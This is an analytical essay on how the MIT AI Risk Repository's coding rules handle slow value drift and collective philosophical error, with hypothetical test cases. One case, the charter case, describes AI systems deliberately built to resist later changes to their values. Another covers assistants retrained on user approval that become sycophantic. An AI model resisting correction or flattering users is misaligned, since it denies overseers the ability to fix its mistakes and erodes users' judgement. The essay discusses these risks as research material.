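# Coding value drift and collective philosophical error in the MIT AI Risk Repository

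## The MIT AI Risk Repository and its coding rules

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a free public database of the risks that published documents ascribe to artificial intelligence. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and several partner organisations read these documents, record each risk with a quotation and page number, and classify it separately by its cause and by the type of hazard or harm. They started the project because the existing literature was hard to use. Authors used terms such as "privacy" and "existential" risk to mean different things, and most lists of AI risks had no stated theory behind them. Auditors and regulators had dozens of lists to choose from and no way to combine them.

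Many entries in the database concern machines that malfunction or people who misuse them. Some failures are harder to classify. People's values could slowly change for the worse over decades of living with AI systems, or a society could sincerely adopt a wrong answer to a philosophical question and act on it. In such cases people go wrong, whether or not the machines do too. The wording of the repository's categories and its coding rules determine whether it can represent these failures.

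### How the repository grew

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) presented the first version in *The AI Risk Repository*, with 777 risks from 43 documents. Peter Slattery and Alexander Saeri work at MIT FutureTech, a research group. Their eight co-authors came from FutureTech and other organisations, including the University of Queensland, KU Leuven and the non-profit Future of Life Institute. In April 2024 the team searched Scopus, a large index of academic literature, and seven preprint servers. These searches and suggestions from experts produced 17,288 articles. The team screened 7,945 of them, using machine-learning software to put the articles most likely to be relevant first, and read 91 in full. Of the 43 documents included, 21 came from the search, 13 from following citations and 9 from experts.

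The database, which its authors call "living", has more than doubled since. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Patterns*, reports 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The classification by harm gained one subdomain, for risks that arise when several AI systems interact, bringing the total from 23 to 24. The classification by cause kept its three dimensions and nine levels.

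In 2024, the team included a document only if it proposed a framework, taxonomy or other structured classification of AI risks across several sectors and locations. It excluded book chapters, theses, commentaries and editorials, as well as documents that covered a single category of risk or discussed the sources of risk very abstractly. A concern that appears only in a philosophical essay therefore cannot enter the database until somebody puts it on a general list of AI risks. This limit is sensible for a review of taxonomies, but it means that a gap in the database may reflect what the writers of such lists tend to include rather than a defect in the categories.

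### What counts as an AI risk

Slattery and colleagues define an AI risk as "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence associated with the development or deployment ...". They adapted this from the Society for Risk Analysis's definition of risk.

The definition is very broad. It sets no threshold of probability or severity, and "associated with" is weaker than "caused by", so a harm can count even when the AI system works exactly as its makers wanted. "Occurrence" perhaps fits a single event better than a process that takes forty years, though the wording doesn't rule out such a process. The most important word is "unfortunate", and the definition does not specify by whose standards an occurrence is unfortunate. This hardly matters for a privacy breach, but it matters a good deal when the standards people judge by are what changes.

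The team discarded 43 of the 777 extracted items because they did not fit its definition of risk. It could not have taken a definition from the original 43 documents, because only three of them explicitly defined risk, and each defined it differently.

### The three causal dimensions

While reading, the team found two kinds of framework that it could not combine. Some described in general terms how, when or why AI becomes dangerous, with categories like "diffusion of responsibility". Others listed specific hazards, such as noisy training data. The broad categories did not fit naturally into a list of specific hazards, so the team built two classifications and applied both to every risk it could.

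The Causal Taxonomy has three dimensions: Entity, Intent and Timing. Each has two main levels and a third called "Other". The quotations below come from the 2024 definitions.

| Dimension | Level | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human | A risk "caused by a decision or action made by humans" |
| Entity | AI | A risk "caused by a decision or action made by an AI system" |
| Entity | Other | A risk with "some other reason" behind it, or one that "is ambiguous" |
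| Intent | Intentional | A risk that comes from "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal" |
| Intent | Unintentional | A risk that comes from "an unexpected outcome from pursuing a goal" |
| Intent | Other | A risk that the source presents "without clearly specifying the intentionality" |
| Timing | Pre-deployment | A risk that "occurs before the AI is deployed" |
| Timing | Post-deployment | A risk that "occurs after the AI model has been trained and deployed" |
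| Timing | Other | A risk that the source presents "without a clearly specified time of occurrence" |

"Entity" records the main cause of the risk. A coder chooses "AI" when a document attributes the harm to something a system does, such as generating harmful content. "Human" covers people who choose poor training data, design a system maliciously or use it improperly. Slattery and colleagues illustrate "Other" with a sentence about the complicated chain of software tools behind language models, which either people or AI systems might exploit.

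Coders assign Intent according to whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal. For example, they code a risk as Intentional if programmers build a system to deceive, and as Unintentional if a system picks up a bias because its training data were incomplete. If a document says only that external tools bring privacy problems, it doesn't indicate intent, so they code the risk as Other.

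To code timing, the team defined deployment as the point when end users, not just developers, are using the product. A vulnerability caused by a programming error arises before deployment, and misuse arises after it. Generative models consume energy and water both before and after deployment, so this consumption is coded as Other.

### The seven domains

The Domain Taxonomy classifies the same risks by hazard or harm. Its seven domains are:

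1. Discrimination and toxicity: unfair treatment, harmful content, and systems that work less well for some groups.
2. Privacy and security: leaks of sensitive information, and attacks on AI systems.
3. Misinformation: false output, and damage to a shared sense of reality.
4. Malicious actors and misuse: propaganda, surveillance, fraud, cyberattacks and weapons.
5. Human-computer interaction: overreliance on AI, and loss of human agency.
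6. Socioeconomic and environmental harms: concentrated power, inequality, devalued human work, races between developers, weak governance and ecological damage.
7. AI system safety, failures and limitations: systems that pursue goals of their own, have dangerous capabilities, perform unreliably or resist explanation, along with the welfare of AI systems and the risks of their interaction.

Subdomains 4.2 and 4.3 are swapped between the repository's website and the paper, which matters when checking codes against the originals. The repository's home page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, lists fraud as 4.2 and cyberattacks as 4.3.

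### The rules for coding

The most important rule is that coders record a risk as its source presents it, without asking what really causes the harm or guessing what an author probably meant. Slattery and colleagues took this rule from grounded theory, a social research method that builds categories from the material so that researchers do not impose a theory on it.

Three sample sentences about AI bias against some groups, taken from the team's early coding guide, show the effect. One says that somebody could design the bias deliberately, and it is coded as intentional. Another says that incomplete training data could produce the bias by accident, and it is coded as unintentional. The third says only that AI may have an unfair bias, and it is coded as "both", which became Other in the finished scheme. The codes differ because of the sentences' wording, even though the harm to a rejected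 job applicant might be the same in each case.

A code in the repository therefore describes a text. The number of entries under Entity: AI shows how often authors blame AI systems, which may differ from how often AI systems are at fault. The rule keeps the coders' own theories of AI risk out of the database, as it must if the database is to serve people with opposed theories. However, the database also inherits whatever is vague or mistaken in its sources, because coders may not correct a sentence that blames the wrong party.

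The remaining rules deal with overlap. In the Causal Taxonomy, each risk gets exactly one level in each dimension, and a risk that fits several levels of a dimension goes to Other. For example, if a document says that a danger can arise both before and after deployment, its Timing is Other. The Domain Taxonomy has no domain called Other, and when a risk fits several domains, the coder picks the most relevant one. Slattery and colleagues say that the domains are not mutually exclusive, and give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could belong under misinformation or malicious use.

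Users can therefore tell from an "Other" under Timing in the Causal Taxonomy that the source was mixed or silent, but they cannot tell from a subdomain in the Domain Taxonomy whether it fitted the risk perfectly or only slightly better than two others. The team's account of its coding gives no test for which category is most relevant, so this is left to the judgement of the coder, who normally worked alone and brought doubtful cases to the team.

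### Where the causal categories came from

The team developed its categories using best-fit framework synthesis, a method for reviewing a field quickly. Researchers choose the published framework that best suits their purpose and code their material against it. They then look for themes in whatever does not fit and revise the framework to include them, repeating this until the categories stop changing. Starting from an existing framework saves a lot of time, but Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that it also gives researchers a particular perspective, which may not match that of the documents they are coding.

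The team started the Domain Taxonomy from a 2022 classification of language-model risks by Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind. Its six areas remain in domains 1 to 6, and domain 7 holds much of what did not fit them. The team started the Causal Taxonomy from Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), which surveyed the circumstances that might lead to a malicious AI system. The MIT team dates the paper to 2016, when it appeared at a conference workshop. They chose it because it was simple, comprehensive, sufficiently well defined and widely cited (116 citations at the time).

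Yampolskiy's scheme is a grid of eight paths to dangerous AI, labelled A to H. The two rows are the stages before and after deployment, and the four columns are causes. Three causes are external to the system ("on purpose", "by mistake" and "environment"). The fourth, "independently", is internal and covers an AI that becomes dangerous through its own development, for example by improving itself. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016), which restates the taxonomy, explains "on purpose" as the deliberate acts of unethical people and "environment" as miscellaneous effects of a system's surroundings. According to *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019), Yampolskiy wanted to cover every path to a dangerous system, however unlikely the path or small the damage.

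In all eight cells of Yampolskiy's grid, the AI system is what becomes dangerous. People can influence the system, but the failure itself always occurs in the system. This suits Yampolskiy's aim of explaining dangerous machines, but it is an odd starting point for a scheme meant to cover every unfortunate occurrence associated with AI. The MIT team relaxed this restriction considerably. Its coders ask what causes a risk, and a risk no longer has to be an AI system becoming dangerous.

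To use the grid for coding, the team first split Yampolskiy's "cause" into two questions: whether the risk came from inside or outside the system, and whether anyone intended it. The team then went through three rounds of revision.

| Version | Source of the risk | Intent | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version | Cause: internal, external, both, unclear | Intentional, unintentional, both, environmental, unclear | Pre-deployment, post-deployment, both, unclear |
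| After round 1 | Actor: AI, human, environmental, other, ambiguous | Intentional, unintentional, both, ambiguous | Pre-deployment, post-deployment, both, ambiguous |
| After round 2 | Actor: AI, human, other | Intentional, unintentional, other | Pre-deployment, post-deployment, other |
| After round 3 | Entity: AI, human, other | The same levels, with fuller definitions | The same levels |

In the first round, three authors coded a set of risks and found "cause" too broad, because intent and timing also seemed to be part of the cause. They had been recording the main actor, so they renamed the dimension "actor". They replaced "unclear" with "ambiguous" because "unclear" was easy to confuse with "unintentional". They also wanted to separate risks with an ambiguous actor from risks with a definite actor that was neither human nor AI, such as the aliens mentioned in one document.

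In the same round, the coders moved the "environmental" code from the intent dimension to the actor dimension. It had covered risks without an intentional actor, and its sample sentence was that AI might have unexpected negative effects because of complexity. The coders moved it because they had used it only to mark the absence of an actor. They added that every risk with this code could also be coded as unintentional.

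In the second round, two authors reduced each dimension to three levels. They found that most of the clearly described risks involved either a human or an AI and arose either before or after deployment, so the rest could share a single leftover category. They dropped "environmental" and moved "both" and "ambiguous" into Other. In the third round, four experts and potential users reviewed the result. One objected that "actor" blurs the line between agents and tools, since people kill people with guns but guns are not actors, and the team replaced it with "entity". The team also rewrote the definitions of intent, which had been circular, and postponed a suggestion to code severity and probability.

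The second round made the scheme much easier to use and probably lost little information about most of the literature, but it erased two distinctions. A document that argues in detail that people and AI systems cause a harm together now receives the same code as one that never mentions causes. Harms that build up out of circumstances, without anyone in particular acting, no longer have their own label and are coded as Other, along with harms caused by aliens.

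The starting version also used a sentence saying that language models should pay more attention to universally accepted societal values as an example of a risk with unclear timing. So from the beginning, the coders had encountered a statement about values and morality whose timing they could not determine.

### A simple case, coded in full

Suppose a document warns that political campaigners may win votes with fake news written by a language model. Slattery and colleagues use almost the same case to illustrate Path B in Yampolskiy's grid, which covers dangers caused on purpose by something external after deployment. The codes below come from applying the finished rules to the hypothetical document, not from the MIT database.

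The Entity is Human because the document attributes the harm to a decision by the campaigners, even though a model writes all of the false stories. The Intent is Intentional because the campaigners expect to mislead voters in pursuing their goal. The Timing is Post-deployment because the campaigners are end users of a finished product.

The two obvious candidates for the subdomain are 3.1 (false or misleading information) and 4.1 (disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale). According to their descriptions, 3.1 covers accidental falsehoods and 4.1 covers deliberate deception, so the full code is Human, Intentional, Post-deployment, 4.1.

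Suppose the document had instead warned that language models in public use sometimes make up political news by mistake, and that readers believe it. The Entity would then be AI, the Intent would be Unintentional and the subdomain would be 3.1, while the Timing would stay the same. If the document had said only that fake political news will increase in the age of language models, the coder would have no clear entity or intent, and probably no clear timing, so all three dimensions would be coded as Other. The coder would still have to choose one subdomain without knowing whether anyone meant to deceive.

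## Slow value drift and collective philosophical error

Slow value drift and collective philosophical error are harder to recognise than fake political news. When somebody lies or a system states something false, a fact-checker can point to the false sentence. But drift and philosophical error can happen even when everyone is honest, every AI system follows its instructions and all the factual claims in circulation are correct.

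Slow value drift is a gradual change in people's values that no good argument produced and that they would reject on careful reflection. Suppose that over a generation people stop caring much about keeping promises to friends because breaking them has become easy. Their values have drifted if no good argument led to the change and it would dismay them on reflection. Both conditions are necessary. A man who grows fond of a city by living there has changed without an argument, but he is happy with the change, so it isn't drift. A woman who gives up meat because of a sound argument hasn't drifted either, even if she misses her old habits.

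A society makes a collective philosophical error when its members share a sincere belief in a wrong answer to a philosophical question and act on it. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) calls such questions "conceptual" and describes them as questions where nobody has realistic access to the true answer and no method for finding it is widely accepted, but people can make progress by debating arguments. Questions about ethics, free will and consciousness are typical examples. A mistake confined to philosophy seminars is not a collective error, and neither is an official doctrine that citizens only pretend to believe. The mistake need not be a moral one. For example, a society could be wrong about which beings are conscious and treat some conscious beings terribly as a result.

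Value drift is a change in what people care about, while philosophical error is a mistake in what they believe. Either can lead to the other. People whose values have drifted may find a bad theory attractive, and people who accept a bad theory may stop caring about something because of it.

### Where the concerns come from

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, has long argued that AI safety researchers pay too little attention to defects in people, which he calls human safety problems. Machine-learning systems often fail in situations unlike those in their training data, and Dai suspects that human values fail in the same way. The wiki page *Human safety problem* quotes a description of a human as "a really badly designed AI" that has passed safety tests only for a narrow range of situations.

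Dai applies this to aligned AI systems, meaning systems that try to do what their users want. Such systems could give people new powers faster than their moral development can keep up. They could offer pleasures even harder to resist than social media. If people asked for help with a moral question, the systems could produce persuasive but wrong arguments without any intent to deceive. A system that tries many ways of pleasing someone may also find ones that exploit a weakness in that person's values, even if no one intends it to.

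The analogy between people and machine-learning systems is imperfect because image classifiers can fail on pictures almost identical to those they trained on, whereas explicit human reasoning has worked well in environments very unlike the one it evolved in. People can also notice when their instincts and their reasoning disagree. This check is less useful when both go wrong in the same direction, as when people reason their way to a conclusion they already wanted.

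The economist Robin Hanson has a related worry that doesn't depend on AI. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he observes that people who reach old age expect to see new houses and gadgets but find that the culture has changed too, apparently down to its deepest values. *I Fear Maladaptive Culture* (Hanson, 2024) argues that cultural evolution, rather than reason, mainly drives these rapid changes in norms.

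Hanson's word "maladaptive" implies a different standard from the one in the definition of slow value drift. Falling fertility, one of his examples, could be maladaptive without being drift in the sense used here if a society had thought carefully about having few children and was content with it. His forecasts are also open to dispute. A contributor to *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument*, an online discussion, doubts that high-fertility groups such as the Amish will dominate within two centuries, because a lot can happen in that time and the Amish may become more liberal. Hanson does add a reason to expect that values can change a great deal without anyone having argued for the change.

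The best-developed case for collective error is the philosopher Evan Williams's *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), which argues that liberal Western societies are probably committing some terrible wrong without knowing it. Williams defines a moral catastrophe as serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of society are responsible. He gives two arguments.

One argument is inductive. Nearly every past society had horrific moral blind spots, and many of the people who kept slaves or tortured prisoners sincerely thought well of themselves. The Romans, for example, were proud of having abolished human sacrifice while they still crucified people. The present generation is in a similar position, so it probably has blind spots too. This argument doesn't assume that present values are correct, because past societies disagreed so deeply about morality that most of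 them must have been wrong if there is a right answer at all, whatever it is.

Williams's other argument is disjunctive. A society can go wrong about who has moral standing, about punishment, about foreign wars, about redistribution and about its duties to later generations, and often it can go wrong in two opposite directions. Suppose it is 95% confident on each of 15 independent questions that it is not making a catastrophic mistake. The probability that it is right on all 15 is then

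$$0.95^{15} \approx 0.46,$$

so it is more likely than not that at least one of its practices is a catastrophe.

The 95% is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on whether the errors are independent. With the same 5% chance of error on each question, the chance of at least one catastrophe is only 5% if the errors always occur together and 75% if no two can occur together. Williams points to pairs of errors that exclude each other, such as punishing criminals too harshly and too leniently, which raise the chance of at least one catastrophe. A general flaw in a society's moral reasoning would lower it by producing many errors at once. The argument therefore gives stronger support for taking the risk seriously than for believing that a catastrophe is probable.

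### How these failures differ from others

On a narrow definition, an AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers or users did not want it to have. Value drift and philosophical error can both happen without this. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad note that technical proposals often assume AI should be aligned with human preferences, which they think is far from obvious. A system that is perfectly aligned in this narrow sense will carry out its users' mistakes. Some writers define alignment more broadly, so that it includes following correct ethical principles or the wishes people would have if they were better informed. The two failures then count as misalignment, but the word no longer distinguishes systems that pursue unwanted goals from systems that do what mistaken users want.

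Misinformation is false or misleading information about facts. Williams doesn't think the difference between factual and moral mistakes matters much for guilt. He compares a man who supports genocide because he believes in a conspiracy with one who supports it as a just punishment, and finds neither much guiltier than the other. The difference matters a lot for prevention, however, because better evidence could in principle refute the conspiracy theory, while fact-checking can't refute a theory of just punishment. Williams's category of moral catastrophes includes those that rest on purely factual mistakes, so it is wider than collective philosophical error in this respect.

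Dai treats deliberate manipulation, in which people use AI systems to change the values of others for their own benefit, as a separate problem from unintended drift. He thinks attackers have an advantage because they can easily measure whether the target has adopted the desired values, while defenders have to tell manipulation apart from useful information. In the discussion below Dai's *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replies that deliberate corruption looks like a problem of incentives, which policy might solve. That reply does not apply to drift that nobody intends.

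Legitimate moral change is the hardest of these to separate from drift, because the two can look the same from outside. The blog post *Moral Catastrophes and Progress* (2020) cites the philosopher Michael Huemer, who takes the decline of slavery, torture and genocidal war as a sign that humanity is approaching objectively correct values. A slaveholder in 1800 would have seen the same change as decay. The definition identifies drift by what caused a change and whether people would endorse it after reflection, not by how fast it happened or how many people it upset. A historian may be unable to establish either the cause or whether people would endorse the change.

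### Why AI might make both failures worse

Dai's posts support an argument that AI will make these failures more common and harder to undo. He does not set it out in this form, but it needs roughly five premises:

1. A good long-term future depends on answering some hard philosophical questions correctly.
2. Human values and judgement become unreliable in very unfamiliar situations, and advanced AI will create many of these quickly.
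3. AI speeds up fields with checkable answers more than it speeds up philosophy.
4. People will nevertheless turn to AI systems for advice on values and philosophy, and the advice will influence them.
5. Societies will not correct the resulting mistakes before they spread or become permanent.

Dai asserts the opening premise in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*. When a reader there asked whether a pretty good future might be easy to reach even if the best possible one is not, he conceded a significant chance that people will be lucky, but thought it unwise to rely on this when humanity's prospects are at stake. The premise is therefore weaker than it first appears. It is only that philosophical mistakes could do great harm, which is enough for the argument.

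The premise about unfamiliar situations rests on the human safety problems described above. It is plausible, but the argument for it is mostly by analogy, and Dai himself has asked for empirical work on how serious these problems are.

The claim about checkable answers has a technical and a commercial basis. Developers can automatically reward a model for a correct proof or a program that runs, but they have no such test for a correct theory of justice. Dai also expects companies to spend more on technical than on philosophical ability because customers will pay more for technical ability. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, lists the topics of an interview in *Could AI help solve philosophy*. One was the still open question of whether the wisdom of the most advanced AI systems must lag dangerously behind their ability in coding, mathematics and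 science.

Shah raises a good objection to this premise. Technology already advances faster than philosophy, so the premise is an argument about AI only if AI makes the gap grow faster than it otherwise would. He tentatively suggests that AI might do the opposite, because he thinks humans are only just capable of philosophy and AI may therefore have more room to improve on them there. Dai replies that the obvious way to speed up philosophy with machine learning is to train systems to imitate human philosophers. He considers this risky and says nobody has proposed a better way.

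*Can AI do philosophy?*, which the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog wrote as a visiting scholar at Forethought, gives further reasons for optimism. Philosophy needs hardly any experiments, so lab work won't hold up progress. Humans acquired some philosophical knowledge even though evolution selected them for reproduction rather than insight into metaphysics, so a generally intelligent machine might acquire it too. Bentham's Bulldog sees about a 60% chance that AI could in principle discover the right answers to important moral questions, and thinks AI would likely come closer to them than people do in any case. If this is right, AI could reduce collective philosophical error. But the blogger also admits that careful reasoning may only make beliefs consistent with each other, which wouldn't correct a thinker who starts from wrong premises.

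The premise about advice applies to how developers train AI systems as well as how people use them. Cooper and colleagues warn that training a model heavily to please its users can make it sycophantic and worsen its judgement. They add that safety training could make models worse at questioning widely accepted ideas. An outline of another Forethought podcast contains a similar concern, that people who reject moral conclusions because they seem "weird" could lock in something mediocre.

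The premise about correction is where Dai and Shah disagree most. Dai has collected five ways in which things might go right:

- People solve the important philosophical problems in advance and program in the answers.
- They solve metaphilosophy, which means understanding philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that in.
- AI systems learn to do philosophy from humans, or from simulations of humans.
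- Humanity stops technological progress before it settles space and spends thousands or millions of years on what writers on this subject call a long reflection.
- AI systems remain corrigible, meaning that they accept correction from their users, and enough users care about philosophy to get it right eventually.

Dai expects something to go wrong on each path, given competition and human weakness. One reader objected that listing only difficult-looking options may just show a lack of imagination. Dai replied that he never claimed the list was complete, and that repeatedly failing to find an easy approach is still some evidence of difficulty.

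Shah is most hopeful about corrigible systems. He argues that overseers who care about philosophy will think about value drift and can tell their systems to be careful. Dai points out that a corrigible system has to ask its users questions, which may themselves influence the users' values. Shah answers that the system could postpone any dangerous questions until it has helped people work out a theory of value corruption. This seems reasonable for a few cautious overseers with plenty of time, but it is less convincing for a product that hundreds of millions of people use every day, because its maker has a commercial reason to have it answer at once.

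### How well AI systems do philosophy

Cooper and colleagues tested one part of philosophical ability, judging critiques of arguments. They collected 951 critiques of argumentative texts on subjects such as ethics, philosophy of mind and politics, and compared experts' ratings of how well each critique succeeded with language models' ratings. The main score is the share of pairs of critiques that a model ranked in the wrong order, with more weight on pairs that the expert considered far apart. GPT-5 did best, with an error of 0.080, against 0.173 for random ratings. Newer and larger models generally did better.

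In one example, Claude Opus 4 misjudged a critique of an argument meant to derive an "ought" from an "is". The argument is that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. According to the critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". Claude Opus 4 gave the critique 0.9 out of 1 and praised its insight, but three experts gave it 0, 0 and 0.05 because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. The experts gave almost full marks to a different critique, that the "ought" is hidden in the claim that all her beliefs are true.

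The team also compared models with and without "thinking", the long reasoning before an answer that has brought large gains in mathematics and coding. Thinking made little difference here. With it, Claude Opus 4.1 improved from 0.090 to 0.086 and Claude Sonnet 4 worsened from 0.098 to 0.112, both within the margin of error. Cooper and colleagues guess that developers train this ability mainly on problems with checkable answers and that it does not carry over to philosophy, which is what the third premise predicts.

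The evidence is only suggestive. OpenAI's reasoning models took the top two places in the ranking, so such training is evidently compatible with good philosophical judgement. Most of the ratings came from one person, Emery Cooper, and the ranking measures agreement with her. The newest models tested date from August 2025, and more than a year of rapid progress has followed. *ArgBench* (2026), which combines 46 existing tasks on argumentation, partly supports the finding. Across five families of language models, judging the quality of arguments was the hardest skill, but it was also the one that step-by-step reasoning helped most.

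AI systems have done very well in law, a neighbouring field. The University of Copenhagen (2026) describes an experiment in which 16 American law professors wrote answers to 40 questions about contract law and then compared anonymous answers by colleagues and by language models. In 2,918 comparisons, the professors preferred the models' answers about 75% of the time. Law also depends on judgement, so this counts against the idea that AI is good only where answers can be checked. However, these were short answers for students, which mostly explain a subject that experts already understand. The result also raises a concern about collective error, because experts who prefer an AI system's answers will tend to accept its mistakes too.

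The evidence on how well models do philosophy is mostly anecdotal so far. Bentham's Bulldog's personal impression is that current models are better at it than most undergraduates and worse than doctoral students. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Simon Goldstein explains how *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published a paper written mostly by Claude. He supplied the thesis, developed some of the arguments and corrected errors, so the paper is not evidence that a model can do such work alone. The *AI Philosophy Competition*, organised by Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley, may be a better test. Philosophers including David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves will judge essays written mainly by AI. Entries close on 31 October 2026, and the organisers expect to announce results at the end of January.

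Even excellent AI-written philosophy could make errors harder to correct. *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), a guest piece in Daily Nous, notes that readers cannot check everything themselves, so they take an article more seriously when demanding experts approved it or a colleague they respect chose the words with care. It argues that they have less reason to do so when a model wrote the text and a person merely approved it. In a field without checkable answers, readers have few other signals to rely on.

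### By what standard is a change an error?

Calling a change "drift" or a belief an "error" assumes a standard, and many people would dispute any standard proposed. Moral anti-realists deny that there are moral facts independent of human attitudes. On a strong version of this view, a society's basic values can differ from those of other societies but cannot be wrong. Williams openly assumes that this view is false and addresses his argument to fellow moral realists. A reader replying to a LessWrong post also called *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* accepts that people in 2125 may condemn the society of 2025, but insists that there is "no one true reference frame" from which to judge either.

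Defenders of cultural change, who need not be anti-realists, can object instead that what Hanson calls drift is largely the disappearance of norms that never had a good justification, and that people who complain about drift are often just defending the values they grew up with. *How to prevent “aligned” AIs from unintentionally corrupting human values?*, a reply to Dai, similarly argues that the same change can count as corruption under one ethical system and improvement under another. It adds that the natural baseline for comparison, the values people would have had without AI, becomes harder to work out the longer people live with AI.

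The usual reply appeals to reflective endorsement. A change is for the worse if the people who undergo it would reject it after thinking carefully, with accurate information and without pressure. Most anti-realists can accept this standard because it comes from the people themselves. They do not believe in moral facts, but they can agree that someone has acquired a desire she would rather not have. The standard also answers the charge of nostalgia, because people can reject an old norm on reflection as easily as a new one. Any change they would endorse on reflection is acceptable, including the end of slavery.

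However, one serious limit of this standard is that it does not specify whose reflection counts. People at the start of a thirty-year change may reject it while their grandchildren, reflecting just as carefully from the values they now have, endorse it. Counting only the grandparents' reflection favours past values, but under a standard that counts only the grandchildren's, a sufficiently thorough corruption of values would pass.

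People can also reach different conclusions depending on how they reflect. Some should perhaps trust reflection less than their instincts, as when a grand theory implies that killing a class of people will bring about a golden age. And if people reflect with the help of the AI systems that changed their values, their reflection is no longer an independent test of those changes.

Collective philosophical error also involves a gap between endorsement and truth. A society could reflect as well as humanly possible on whether insects are conscious and still get it wrong, so its reflective endorsement of an answer is at best evidence that the answer is right. An anti-realist about ethics can accept this too, since whether insects are conscious is not a moral question.

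The reply therefore works best for clear cases and leaves many real cases undecided. Coders for the MIT repository do not have to decide them, because under the as-presented rule they record only what the source document says about a risk.

### Three test cases

Three hypothetical cases can test the repository's categories on these failures. The mistake in each is stipulated, so nobody has to prove it before coding the case.

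**The assistants case** is an example of slow value drift. Companies sell obedient, truthful AI assistants that give advice on work, money, friendship and family. Every few months the companies retrain them on users' approval. Users slightly prefer advice that excuses them from tiresome obligations, so each version gives a little more of it, to users whose own standards have already slipped a little. After thirty years the population cares much less about duties to relatives, neighbours and strangers.

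Nobody intended this change. The companies wanted satisfied customers, and the customers wanted help with their problems. An inspector who read any single answer would probably find it sensible for the person who asked, because the harm comes from the overall direction in which millions of answers shift people's values. To avoid the dispute about whose reflection counts, suppose that both the original users and their grandchildren would reject the change if they carefully compared the old and new values without an assistant's help.

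The settled-question case is an example of collective philosophical error. It concerns possible future people, who will exist only if people alive now make certain choices. Williams lists duties to future generations among the things a society could get badly wrong. He thinks the stakes are unusually high because present choices might determine whether humanity spreads to other stars or dies out within a few centuries.

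Suppose that after years of honest debate, experts wrongly conclude that possible future people have almost no moral weight. Governments build this view into their rules for public spending, and their AI advisers agree with it. Everyone then acts competently, the forecasts are accurate, and the money is spent as intended. Programmes to prevent human extinction receive little of it because the loss of future generations hardly matters under the accepted view. There is no false factual claim for anyone to correct. The opposite mistake, giving possible people so much weight that living people suffer badly for their sake, would work equally well for the test.

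The AI advisers make the error last longer by making the agreement look stronger than it is. Bentham's Bulldog suggests treating agreement between different AI systems as a sign that they have found the truth. That is reasonable if the systems reason in really different ways. Here they learned from the same experts, so they would have agreed even if the experts were wrong.

**The charter case** adds value lock-in, which means fixing one set of values in institutions or AI systems so that later correction becomes very hard. In *The Main Sources of AI Risk?*, Dai and Kokotajlo list a version in which people fix their current idea of what is good in an AI system's goals. They list it separately from metaethical error, a mistake about the nature of morality. The separation makes sense because people can lock in good values as well as bad ones, and can make mistakes they can later correct.

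Lock-in is older than AI. In 1861 the United States Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, which would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and prevented any later amendment on the subject. The states did not ratify it. Williams argues that even supporters of slavery should have recognised that they might be wrong and opposed the amendment. He recommends sunset clauses, under which a policy lapses unless people who have lived with it choose to renew it.

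In the charter case, a coalition of governments, companies and civic organisations wants to give AI systems good values. Its members consult widely, write a charter and, before release, deliberately train its values into systems that will run public services for many decades. They also make the systems resist later changes to these values, partly to protect them from future tyrants and partly to prevent the kind of drift in the assistants case. The charter gives no weight to the suffering of animals, and no member of the coalition recognises that this is a mistake.

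The systems work as their designers intended. The coalition installed these values deliberately but did not intend them to be mistaken. When a later generation finds the mistake, the protection against tyrants and drift also prevents that generation from changing the systems, and the charter has no sunset clause.

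## Entity: who is coded as the cause

Under the as-presented rule, a coder can code the assistants case only from a document that describes it, and honest writers could describe it in several ways. The MIT team has not coded any of the three test cases, so the codes in this section come from applying the published rules to hypothetical documents.

If a document says that people handed their everyday moral decisions to assistants and kept choosing the least demanding advice, the coder would choose Human, because the document attributes the harm to people's choices. If a document says that the assistants taught people to neglect their duties, the coder would choose AI. The coder would have little hesitation, because Slattery and colleagues list "disempowering humans" among the things an AI system can do. The same would apply to many accounts of gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly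 lose influence to AI systems. A more careful document might say that users' approval shaped the assistants while the assistants' advice shaped the users. The coder would then choose Other, because the document attributes the harm to both.

All three documents are accurate, but each code leaves something out:

- **Human** leaves out the effect of the advice. It suggests people who used a product carelessly and could have used it better. By the twentieth year, however, the people making the choices have standards that earlier versions of the assistants helped to form.
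- **AI** leaves out where the advice came from. The assistants learned to be lax from their users' approval, so someone who looked for a defect in the system would find an obedient and truthful product.
- **Other** avoids blaming the wrong party, but it doesn't record that people and AI systems both took part.

A user who wants to know what causes slow value drift will therefore find three different answers, depending on the source document.

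### Why a feedback loop has no single cause

Some invented numbers show how the drift builds up. Suppose a survey measures how seriously people take their duties to others on a scale from 0 to 100, and the population starts at 80. Each round of retraining then works like this:

1. Users give the most approval to advice that is one point laxer than their own standards, which is advice at 79.
2. The company retrains the assistant on this approval, so it now gives advice at 79.
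3. Users follow the advice, and their standards move halfway towards it, to 79.5.
4. In the next round, users give the most approval to advice at 78.5, because their own standards have slipped.

Each round lowers the population's standards by half a point, which hardly anyone would notice. Three rounds a year for thirty years is 90 rounds, which lowers the standards by 45 points, to 35.

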